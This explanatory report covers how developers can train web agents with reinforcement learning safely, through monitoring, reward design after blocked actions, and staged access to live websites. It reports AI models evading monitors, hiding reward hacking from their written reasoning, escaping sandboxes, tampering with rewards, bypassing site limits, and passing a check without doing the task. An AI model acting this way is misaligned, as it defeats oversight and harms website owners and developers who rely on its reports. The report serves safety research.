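OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its procedure and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

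An hour is still a long time in a training run, so the clearest signs of escape need to trigger an automatic stop. Applying the rule to all 1,050 daily alerts in the earlier example would also be impractical, and OpenAI reserves round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Like Anthropic's tests of its monitors, this claim is about a case the company already knew about.

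In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents. That same month, OpenAI said it now monitors every RL run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

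## How blocked actions affect what the agent learns

During RL, a refused action can change the rollout's score, and the score changes the model. A developer therefore also has to decide how the training software treats a rollout after a block. There are four main options:

- **Return an error and continue.** The agent learns that the request failed and can try something else. Its score depends only on whether it completes the task.
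- **End the rollout with no reward.** The attempt scores zero, like an ordinary failure.
- **Subtract a penalty.** The attempt scores less than an ordinary failure.
- **Drop the rollout from the data.** The training software ignores the attempt, so the model learns nothing from it.

If a barrier blocks a forbidden route every time, the agent can never earn a reward that way, so the choice matters much less. It matters most when the barrier has gaps or the safeguard is a monitor that misses some cases.

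### A worked example

An agent can attempt a task in two ways. The honest route succeeds 20 per cent of the time. A forbidden route, such as copying the answer from a website that the task rules out, succeeds 50 per cent of the time if the monitor doesn't detect it. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If *d* is the chance of detection and *P* is the penalty, the average score of the forbidden route is:

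value = (1 − *d*) × 0.5 − *d* × *P*

If the forbidden route earns an average of 0.5 when undetected and a penalty of 1 when detected, a 50 per cent chance of detection gives it an expected reward of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The honest route has an expected reward of 0.20, so training favours the honest route. But some forbidden attempts are less conspicuous than others, and the ones that escape detection score higher. If the agent learns from them to cut detection to 10 per cent, the forbidden route's expected reward rises to 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, and training favours it instead.

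The table compares the four options. The honest route is worth 0.20 throughout.

| Response to a detected attempt | Value of the forbidden route at 50% detection | Value at 10% detection | Detection rate above which the honest route wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an error and continue | 0.35 | 0.47 | None: the two are equal at 100% |
| End with no reward | 0.25 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Subtract a penalty of 1 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 20% |
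| Drop the rollout | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |

The first row applies if the agent can still take the honest route after a refusal and succeed as often as usual. In that case, trying the forbidden route first doesn't lower the agent's chance of success unless the wasted steps use up its step limit.

Dropping detected rollouts leaves undetected violations in the data. In a group of four attempts, two might follow the rules and fail, one might take the forbidden route and get caught, and one might take it undetected and succeed. Once the software drops the attempt that was caught, the remaining scores are 0, 0 and 1, which give advantages of −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. The update then reinforces the undetected violation and discourages the attempts that followed the rules. Dropping still gives the agent less incentive to hide violations than a penalty does, because a detected attempt counts neither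 for nor against it. It is also the right response when the developer caused the block, for instance by leaving a necessary host off the allowlist.

A larger penalty can discourage honest attempts too. With a penalty of 10, the honest route has the higher expected reward whenever the detection rate exceeds about 3 per cent. But if the monitor also wrongly penalises 2 per cent of honest rollouts, the expected reward for the honest route is 0.98 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 10 = −0.004. The agent could then do slightly better by giving up immediately and scoring zero.

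Comparing attempts within a group also weakens a large penalty. Under the formula that Yang and colleagues used, scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Changing the forbidden attempt's score from −1 to −10 gives +0.72, +0.50, +0.50 and −1.72. The update discourages the forbidden attempt only a little more, and it reinforces the two ordinary failures about 70% as strongly as the success.

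Blocking a forbidden action is more dependable than penalising it. If the action can't be blocked, the developer can run a second monitor that doesn't affect the agent's score. If the monitor used for scoring raises fewer alarms over time and the second one doesn't, the agent is probably learning to evade detection.

### Learning methods that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek being stopped. In the paper's example, a robot earns more by carrying boxes in from outside than by sorting boxes indoors. Whenever it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as if they were part of the job, outdoor work appears less rewarding than it is, and the robot may learn to stay indoors.

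Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions. Roughly, a learner is safely interruptible if it still converges on the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. The learning method determines whether this happens.

Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate Q(*s*, *a*), the long-run reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the agent receives a reward *r* and reaches a new situation *s*′, and the method moves its estimate towards a target:

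Q-learning target = *r* + *γ* × (the highest Q(*s*′, *a*′) of any available action *a*′)

Sarsa target = *r* + *γ* × (Q(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that the agent actually takes)

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose the best action in the new situation is worth 0.8, but half the time a supervisor forces the agent to stop, which is worth 0. With *r* = 0 and *γ* = 1, the Q-learning target is 0.8 whether or not the supervisor intervenes. The Sarsa target averages 0.4, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid places where people stop it.

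Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible, which is to compute its target using the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. The proofs assume that there are finitely many situations and that the agent can keep returning to all of them. Interruptions may become increasingly frequent, but they must leave the agent enough freedom to keep exploring.

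RL on live websites meets few of these conditions. Pages change constantly, so the agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. Group-based training also scores each rollout by what actually happened, so a stop with no reward counts against every step before it, much as in Sarsa. A penalty departs further from the theory because it changes the reward.

Even where the theory applies, it may not produce the behaviour the developer wants. A safely interruptible agent would learn that the forbidden route is worth 0.5 and the honest one 0.2, and would take the forbidden route whenever nothing stopped it. This neutrality towards interruptions suits routine stops, such as a circuit breaker that pauses traffic to an overloaded shop, since the agent shouldn't learn to avoid slow shops. But when the agent tries to escape the test environment, the developer wants it to learn that the action was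 wrong.

Dropping interrupted rollouts approximates this neutrality only if the stops are unrelated to how the agent behaves. If circuit breakers mostly interrupt long rollouts, short ones will be overrepresented in the remaining data.

### Penalties that teach concealment

Google accidentally showed how a penalty can hide a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

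During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks mentioned in the model's written reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who relied on that reasoning would have thought hacking was declining.

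In a comparable run, Google removed the reasoning from the scorer's input, and the model continued to mention hacks at roughly the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions. This comparison is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a large production run.

OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper on chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning, titled *CoT Monitoring*. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, direct training pressure on the reasoning can quickly produce models that "hide their intent while continuing to misbehave". The researchers also found that monitors that read the reasoning can be far more accurate than those that read only actions. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor in the 2026 incidents, but in many other cases a developer who trains a model to hide its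 intentions loses useful evidence.

If a developer penalises a rollout because the web agent wrote that it planned to get round the proxy, the agent might learn to omit the plan and try anyway. The developer can avoid this by basing penalties on recorded actions and using the agent's written reasoning only for investigation. Penalties on actions can still teach the agent to choose less conspicuous ones, as in the worked example.

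Anthropic says it modified the version of its real-time classifier used in higher-risk RL environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but it hasn't explained how or published results showing whether the change works. Blocking an action and scoring the rollout zero would not be enough by itself, because undetected attempts could still earn a reward.

### A model trained on tasks that reward cheating

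When an agent succeeds by a forbidden route and isn't caught, it may learn more than that one trick. One example is an Opus-sized model that Anthropic trained on 80 environments open to reward hacking. In each environment, either a model had already cheated during a real training run or a reviewer had found a way to cheat.

The company then tested the model in scenarios with elements of the Hugging Face attack and the UK AI Security Institute's incident. Another language model simulated the results of every tool call, so no real systems were at risk. The trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

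The same model had not behaved as badly in the cybersecurity simulations before this training, which is good evidence that the 80 environments caused much of the difference. The experiment doesn't show how much cheating it takes to produce the effect, because Anthropic chose only environments that were open to cheating, unlike a normal production mix.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a fuller account of the experiment, reports that the model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no high reward for misbehaving. It showed no evidence of trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. This narrows the danger but also means ordinary tests could miss it. To check a web agent after training, a developer should include tasks in a closed environment that have a visible score, are difficult to complete honestly and offer a tempting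 but forbidden alternative.

Training can also make a model behave better. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It had found examples of biased reasoning in RL transcripts, but their rate didn't rise during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding such reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for it.

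### How finished agents react to refusals

The most detailed public data on how agents react to blocks comes from Boundary-Bench, a test by Davidovich and colleagues. It shows which kinds of behaviour a training run would have to reward or discourage. It can't show what web agents would learn from a block, because it measures coding agents whose models no longer change.

The researchers tested 12 agents, each a model with its own harness, on 89 command-line tasks at three policy levels:

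- **Control:** the agent has full administrator rights, open internet access and a writable file system.
- **Non-root:** the agent loses its administrator rights.
- **Strictest:** the agent can also reach only 205 listed domains and the model provider's own address, and can write only to a few folders.

Every agent attempted every task three times at each level, for 9,612 trials in total. Each trial began with a pre-flight check, and the researchers discarded any trial that failed it. The agents received no explanation of the policy and saw only ordinary system errors.

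Under the strictest policy, every agent's task success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16 to 167 per cent. The table includes the agents at both ends of each range and the agent with the highest success rate without restrictions.

| Model | Success without restrictions | Success under the strictest policy | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% |
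| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% |

Part of the loss came from seven tasks that the policy made impossible. Six required the agent to write to a protected folder, and one needed a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the allowlist. On the other 82 tasks, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. It did for 50 of the 82 tasks, and average success on those barely changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent. The other 32 needed a different solution, and success on them fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. Replaying known solutions before training can therefore show which tasks are still possible and where agents will meet the most refusals.

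The agents seldom gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of attempts that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 per cent and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8 to 15.5 per cent. But the older web agents that Kara and colleagues tested on WebArena usually gave up after a network error, so persistence varies greatly between agents.

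Under the strictest policy, about a third of the trials with complete records contained at least one blocked action. Network refusals made up 90.5 per cent of the 5,800 blocked actions. Trials with at least one network refusal had 10.5 on average, and about 62 per cent of network refusals were repeated requests to a destination the proxy had already refused. Some of these repeats were probably automatic, because package installers retry by default. Penalising every refused request would therefore punish the agent partly for how its tools behave. It would be fairer to count repeated requests to one host as a single refusal, unless the agent itself chose to try again.

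Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 trials of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks under the strictest policy. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. They attributed the rise almost entirely to workarounds, in which the agent built tools from source code or found substitute data through permitted channels. The success rate stayed at about 84 per cent on one task but fell from 90 to 29 per cent on the other.

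These workarounds were allowed, and a developer would normally want to reward them. But an agent that receives only a "403" error can't distinguish a rule it must respect from a fault it may work around. In training, the proxy could return a message saying that the task does not allow access to the host and that the agent should not look for another way to reach it. Boundary-Bench did not test whether clearer messages change agents' behaviour.

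Two flaws in the benchmark's scoring would have been especially harmful in RL. In one task, agents had to build a database program. Many built it in a permitted folder, as the instructions allowed, but the scoring software checked only the location where an administrator would have installed it. Every attempt under the strictest policy failed until the researchers corrected the check, after which 80.6 per cent passed. An agent trained with the original check would have received no reward for following the policy.

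The other flaw let the agent pass without doing the work. The task that needed the Hugging Face file asked for a count of its contents, and the scoring software checked only whether the right number appeared in the answer. Thirteen trials passed by submitting that number. In one that the researchers describe in detail, the agent had never obtained the file. The model may have memorised the answer, but the cause is unknown. In RL, the update would have reinforced the unsupported answer over an honest report that the file was unavailable.

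Impossible tasks also make penalties less effective. In the worked example, with a penalty of 1, the honest route scores better than the forbidden one once the detection rate exceeds 20 per cent. If the policy makes the honest route impossible, its value falls to zero and that threshold rises to 33 per cent. The developer can remove such tasks, or give a small reward when the agent correctly reports that it can't finish one within the rules. That reward should apply only to tasks the developer has confirmed are impossible, or the agent could earn it by giving up on difficult ones.

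## Live websites or copies: the argument over where to train

A developer can avoid most of the risks to other people's websites by training the agent on copies. These range from recordings of real pages to whole websites invented by an AI model. Training on copies needs fewer safeguards, but the agent may learn less about the real web.

### Five kinds of training site

- **Live web:** real websites, where the agent can both read and act.
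- **Live but read-only:** real websites, with a proxy or harness that refuses requests meant to change anything.
- **Stored pages:** recorded responses from real websites, which software plays back to the agent's browser.
- **Working replicas:** rebuilt versions of particular websites, with their own code and database. An order on the replica changes only the replica's records.
- **Generated websites:** invented sites that resemble a type of website, such as a bank or a yoga studio, but no particular one.

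*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Apple made stored pages and generated websites. To record a site, an agent carries out a task on it while software saves every request and response. In training, the software answers each request with the saved response. Exact matching would often fail, because many requests contain a timestamp or session token that changes on every visit, so an automated process finds these parts and writes rules for ignoring them. The team then replayed each recording with the network cut off, and kept about 15,600 in which an agent could still complete the task.

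An agent using a recorded website can reach only what the recording contains. If the agent that made the recording searched a shop for "blue cotton shirt" and a later agent searches for "navy linen shirt", the replay software may have no response to return.

To generate the websites, the researchers gave Claude Code a skill to cover, such as choosing a date, along with one of 1,160 subjects and one of 961 visual styles. They set aside 2,560 of these sites, with 44,227 tasks, for training. They used 10,000 of those tasks in RL, plus 10,000 tasks on stored pages. The generated sites have no server, so the browser stores what the agent puts in a cart.

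*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, a system in which a coding agent rebuilds real websites from screenshots. After a web agent attempts a task on a replica, a program can check the replica's database to see whether the web agent completed it, and the developer can then reset the site. A replica took 83.5 minutes to build and cost $3.60 on average. At that price, replicas of 50 websites would cost $180, and replicas of all 127,645 websites in WebGym would cost about $460,000. But the coding agent failed on 39 of 136 websites, and sites that serve videos or documents are harder to rebuild.

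| Training site | How it could still harm outsiders | Safeguards it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Live web | Any harmful action or excess traffic | All of them |
| Live but read-only | Excess traffic, links that change data when opened, attacks on software flaws | Allowlist, pre-flight check, request rules, rate limits, session caps, circuit breakers, blocked-action log |
| Stored pages | Any live-web harm during recording; an escape during training | All of them during recording; afterwards, a closed network boundary, pre-flight check and log, with secrets removed from the recordings |
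| Working replicas and generated websites | An escape from the training environment | Closed network boundary, pre-flight check, test-only credentials, automatic stops for escape attempts, log |

Training on copies of websites still requires a secure network boundary. In August, Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems. The company has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

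### The case for leaving the live web

The argument for training on copies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can undo some of the harm that an agent does on real websites.
2. Every known safeguard misses some of that harm.
3. Skills that an agent learns on copies carry over to real websites.
4. Developers should therefore train on copies.

Chae and colleagues defend a similar position. They argue that real websites are unsafe to explore, hard to reset and often closed to agents.

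The first premise is hard to dispute, because a wiki's owner can revert an edit but can't recover the time spent finding it, and a detective can't recover days spent on a false lead. A defender of live training could reply that such actions are a small part of browsing, and that a read-only rule would prevent most of them while still letting agents train on real pages. The rule works for purchases, messages and edits, but less well for heavy traffic, links that change data and attacks hidden in ordinary-looking requests. Read-only access therefore reduces irreversible harm without eliminating it.

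The second premise is true of each safeguard taken separately. An allowlist that included the site would not have blocked the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and neither would any ordinary rate limit. Searching the records afterwards can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company's first search missed a set of runs with internet access.

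Several safeguards together miss much less than one alone. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 attempts a harmful form submission, a request rule stops 99 per cent of these, and an independent classifier stops 76 per cent of the rest. At 109,000 rollouts an hour, the agents would attempt 109 harmful submissions an hour, and about one would get through every four hours. That is still about 44 a week, and more if the two safeguards fail on the same cases. Whether this is acceptable depends on the forms, because false police tips could do serious harm while unwanted newsletter sign-ups are only a nuisance.

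### Whether skills carry over

The third premise is empirical. The table shows how training on copies and on live websites changed small models' success rates on live websites.

| Study | Training sites | Model | Test on live websites | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Replicas of 97 websites | Qwen3-4B | 220 tasks | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Chae and colleagues | Replicas of 97 websites | Llama-3.2-3B | The same 220 tasks | 11.4% | 24.5% |
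| Kar and colleagues | Stored pages and generated websites | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of three test sets | 24.8% | 35.6% |
| Bai and colleagues (WebGym) | Live websites | Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,167 tasks, each on a different unseen website | 26.2% | 42.9% |

Instead of using full RL, Chae and colleagues let each model attempt tasks on the replicas, kept the attempts that passed the database check, and trained the model to imitate them. They excluded the test websites from training. Qwen3-4B improved from 29 tasks to 45, only slightly more than the margin of error. Llama's improvement, from 25 tasks to 54, is much more certain. However, training Llama on an existing collection of demonstrations raised its success rate almost as much, to 24.1 per cent, which the researchers attribute to overlap between the collection and the test.

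In the Apple study, the agent gained 10.8 percentage points on live websites and 13.7 on generated websites it had not seen before. This suggests that much of what it learned carried over, although the two tests differ in difficulty. But the model had probably also learned from live sites before RL, when it imitated 51,700 successful rollouts from another agent. Some of that agent's other attempts had failed because of timeouts or because the task no longer fitted the website, which suggests that it was working on live sites.

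The same study compares two kinds of copy fairly directly. Averaged over the three live test sets, the model scored 33.8 per cent after RL on stored pages alone and 35.6 per cent after RL on generated websites alone, though it did slightly better on shopping tasks after training on stored pages. Generated websites can therefore be about as useful for training as stored copies of real ones, perhaps because the agent can do more on them.

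Comparisons between copies and live websites are much weaker. Bai and colleagues started from the same model as the Apple researchers and gained 16.7 points, but they used different tasks, judges and amounts of training. In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues trained a model half the size of Apple's on live websites. It scored 67.0 per cent on Online-Mind2Web and 64.0 per cent on a shopping test, compared with 39.2 and 34.2 per cent for Apple's model.

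Those differences are large, but live training may not explain most of them. The OpenWebRL agent learned from a much larger teacher model, and its official scores came from a browser service that reduces blocking. Kar and colleagues allowed only 30 steps per attempt, and their score fell to 32.6 per cent with 15, so the step limit alone can change a score by several points.

Chae and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a like-for-like comparison. They compared VeriEnv, which trains on replicas, with PAE, which trains on the original website and uses an AI model to score attempts. Training on replicas gave larger and steadier gains on three kinds of website. But the methods also differed in their tasks and scoring, and the "original" websites were self-hosted test sites, not real ones. No published study appears to have compared training the same model on live websites and on copies of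 them, with the same tasks and scoring. The evidence supports the claim that useful skills carry over from copies to live websites, but it doesn't show that copies teach as much as the live web.

### Blocking, safety measures and bad habits

Test results on live websites also depend on which sites block the agent. Chae and colleagues removed 80 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web because the websites blocked agents, so their results apply only to the more accessible sites. Yang and colleagues left unstable and little-visited websites out of their training tasks, and Bai and colleagues stopped visiting sites that blocked their agent. The Apple researchers trained offline partly because of timeouts and bot detection.

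Offline training also avoids sending traffic to live websites and waiting on their rate limits. Apple's local websites responded to an action in 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds otherwise, and RL ran 30 to 40 per cent faster overall. VeriEnv disabled outside network access and left payments, authentication and personal information out of the software interface that its checking programs use. It also recommends cloning a website only with permission, since copying could raise intellectual property concerns.

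Copies of websites can teach agents bad habits as well as useful skills. In a small human review of VeriEnv, 90 per cent of the tasks could be completed, and the automatic check judged success correctly in 76 per cent of cases. Such faults matter because Anthropic has found that training environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. An agent that recognises a copy may also learn to act carelessly there, as Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did in simulated environments.

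Developers can correct some of these problems more easily on a replica than on a live website. Most of VeriEnv's checking errors arose because a reset filled the database with different random data, and rerunning the checking program reveals them. The database also records every change the agent makes, so developers can penalise an unnecessary purchase or deletion even if the agent completed its task. On a live website, they may not be able to see these side effects.

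### Anthropic's suspension of live access

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed Claude's unintended actions on real websites, the company suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations, according to Loupia (2026) in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*. Anthropic will restore access only after confirmation that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) gives a stricter condition in its headline, that Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. A monitor that catches known kinds of behaviour would not guarantee that.

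Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the unintended actions had occurred in internal use as well as in tests, but Anthropic does not appear to have extended the suspension to employees' everyday use of Claude, customers' use, or RL. Some of its RL environments have internet access. The company's summer pause of higher-risk RL environments was a separate measure.

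As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether Anthropic had restored access. The UK AI Security Institute had already made a similar change to its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic points out that in the tests before that change, Mythos 5 ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that the company puts on its generally released models.

These decisions support the view that existing safeguards were inadequate for those tests. They don't show that developers can do without the live web permanently, since Anthropic set a condition for returning to it.

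### The case for live access

An agent that has never worked on real websites will first encounter them when users depend on it, perhaps while it is logged in to someone's bank or buying a plane ticket with real money. Real websites have pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and pages that change between visits, and Kar and colleagues acknowledge that neither their stored pages nor their generated sites capture all of this. A developer who tests on live websites, with a test account and automatic stops in place, can discover that the agent handles one of these badly before the fault affects users, possibly thousands of them on the same day.

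This is a strong argument for testing on live websites, but a weaker one for training on them. Testing usually needs far fewer visits. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, while Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 rollouts in training, 180 times as many. A developer could train on copies and use live websites only to test a fixed version of the model.

However, a small test reveals only common faults. If an agent takes no harmful action in *n* independent attempts, a standard approximation for the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

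highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 attempts without a harmful action, the true rate of harmful actions could still be 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that carried out a million tasks a day for users could take 10,000 harmful actions daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a harmful action, more than half the number of rollouts in OpenWebRL's training run. A thorough live test can therefore put nearly as many websites at risk as live training does.

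### Staged access

Staged access is a middle position that opens real websites to the agent step by step as evidence of its behaviour accumulates. The nearest published practice is Anthropic's August guidance for cybersecurity evaluations, which run offline by default. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether the evaluator can "reliably detect and halt runs" in which the model exceeds its permitted scope.

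For web agents, the stages could be:

1. **Copies only.** The agent learns to search, register, buy and send messages on replicas and generated websites. It moves on after a fixed version has completed a large number of test attempts without a harmful action.
2. **Live but read-only.** The agent visits a small number of real websites, preferably with their owners' agreement. The proxy forwards page views and approved searches and refuses everything else.
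3. **Live with a few permitted actions.** The agent uses test accounts on websites whose owners have agreed. A classifier checks each state-changing action, a small budget limits the total, and a person reviews every one.
4. **Wider live access.** The developer adds websites gradually, with the automatic stops still active.

The read-only stage partly solves the problem of testing for rare faults. If the agent tries to send an invented tip, the proxy blocks the request and the attempt is logged. The developer can then count the agent's attempts to submit something harmful, and nobody receives the submissions. With 50 websites limited to one page load a second each, 30,000 attempts would take a little over two hours. The count would not include harm that follows from an earlier successful submission, such as a second message to someone who replied to the first.

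The agent should return to copies after a serious unintended action at any stage. It should also return after a substantial update to the model, because a clean record for one version is only weak evidence about the next. Continuous RL on live websites is therefore hard to reconcile with staged access, since each update produces a slightly different model. The developer can instead do most of the training on copies and use what is learned from live tests to improve them. For example, if the agent repeatedly submits a form while trying to close a pop-up, an engineer can add the same pop-up to the copies and train the agent there.
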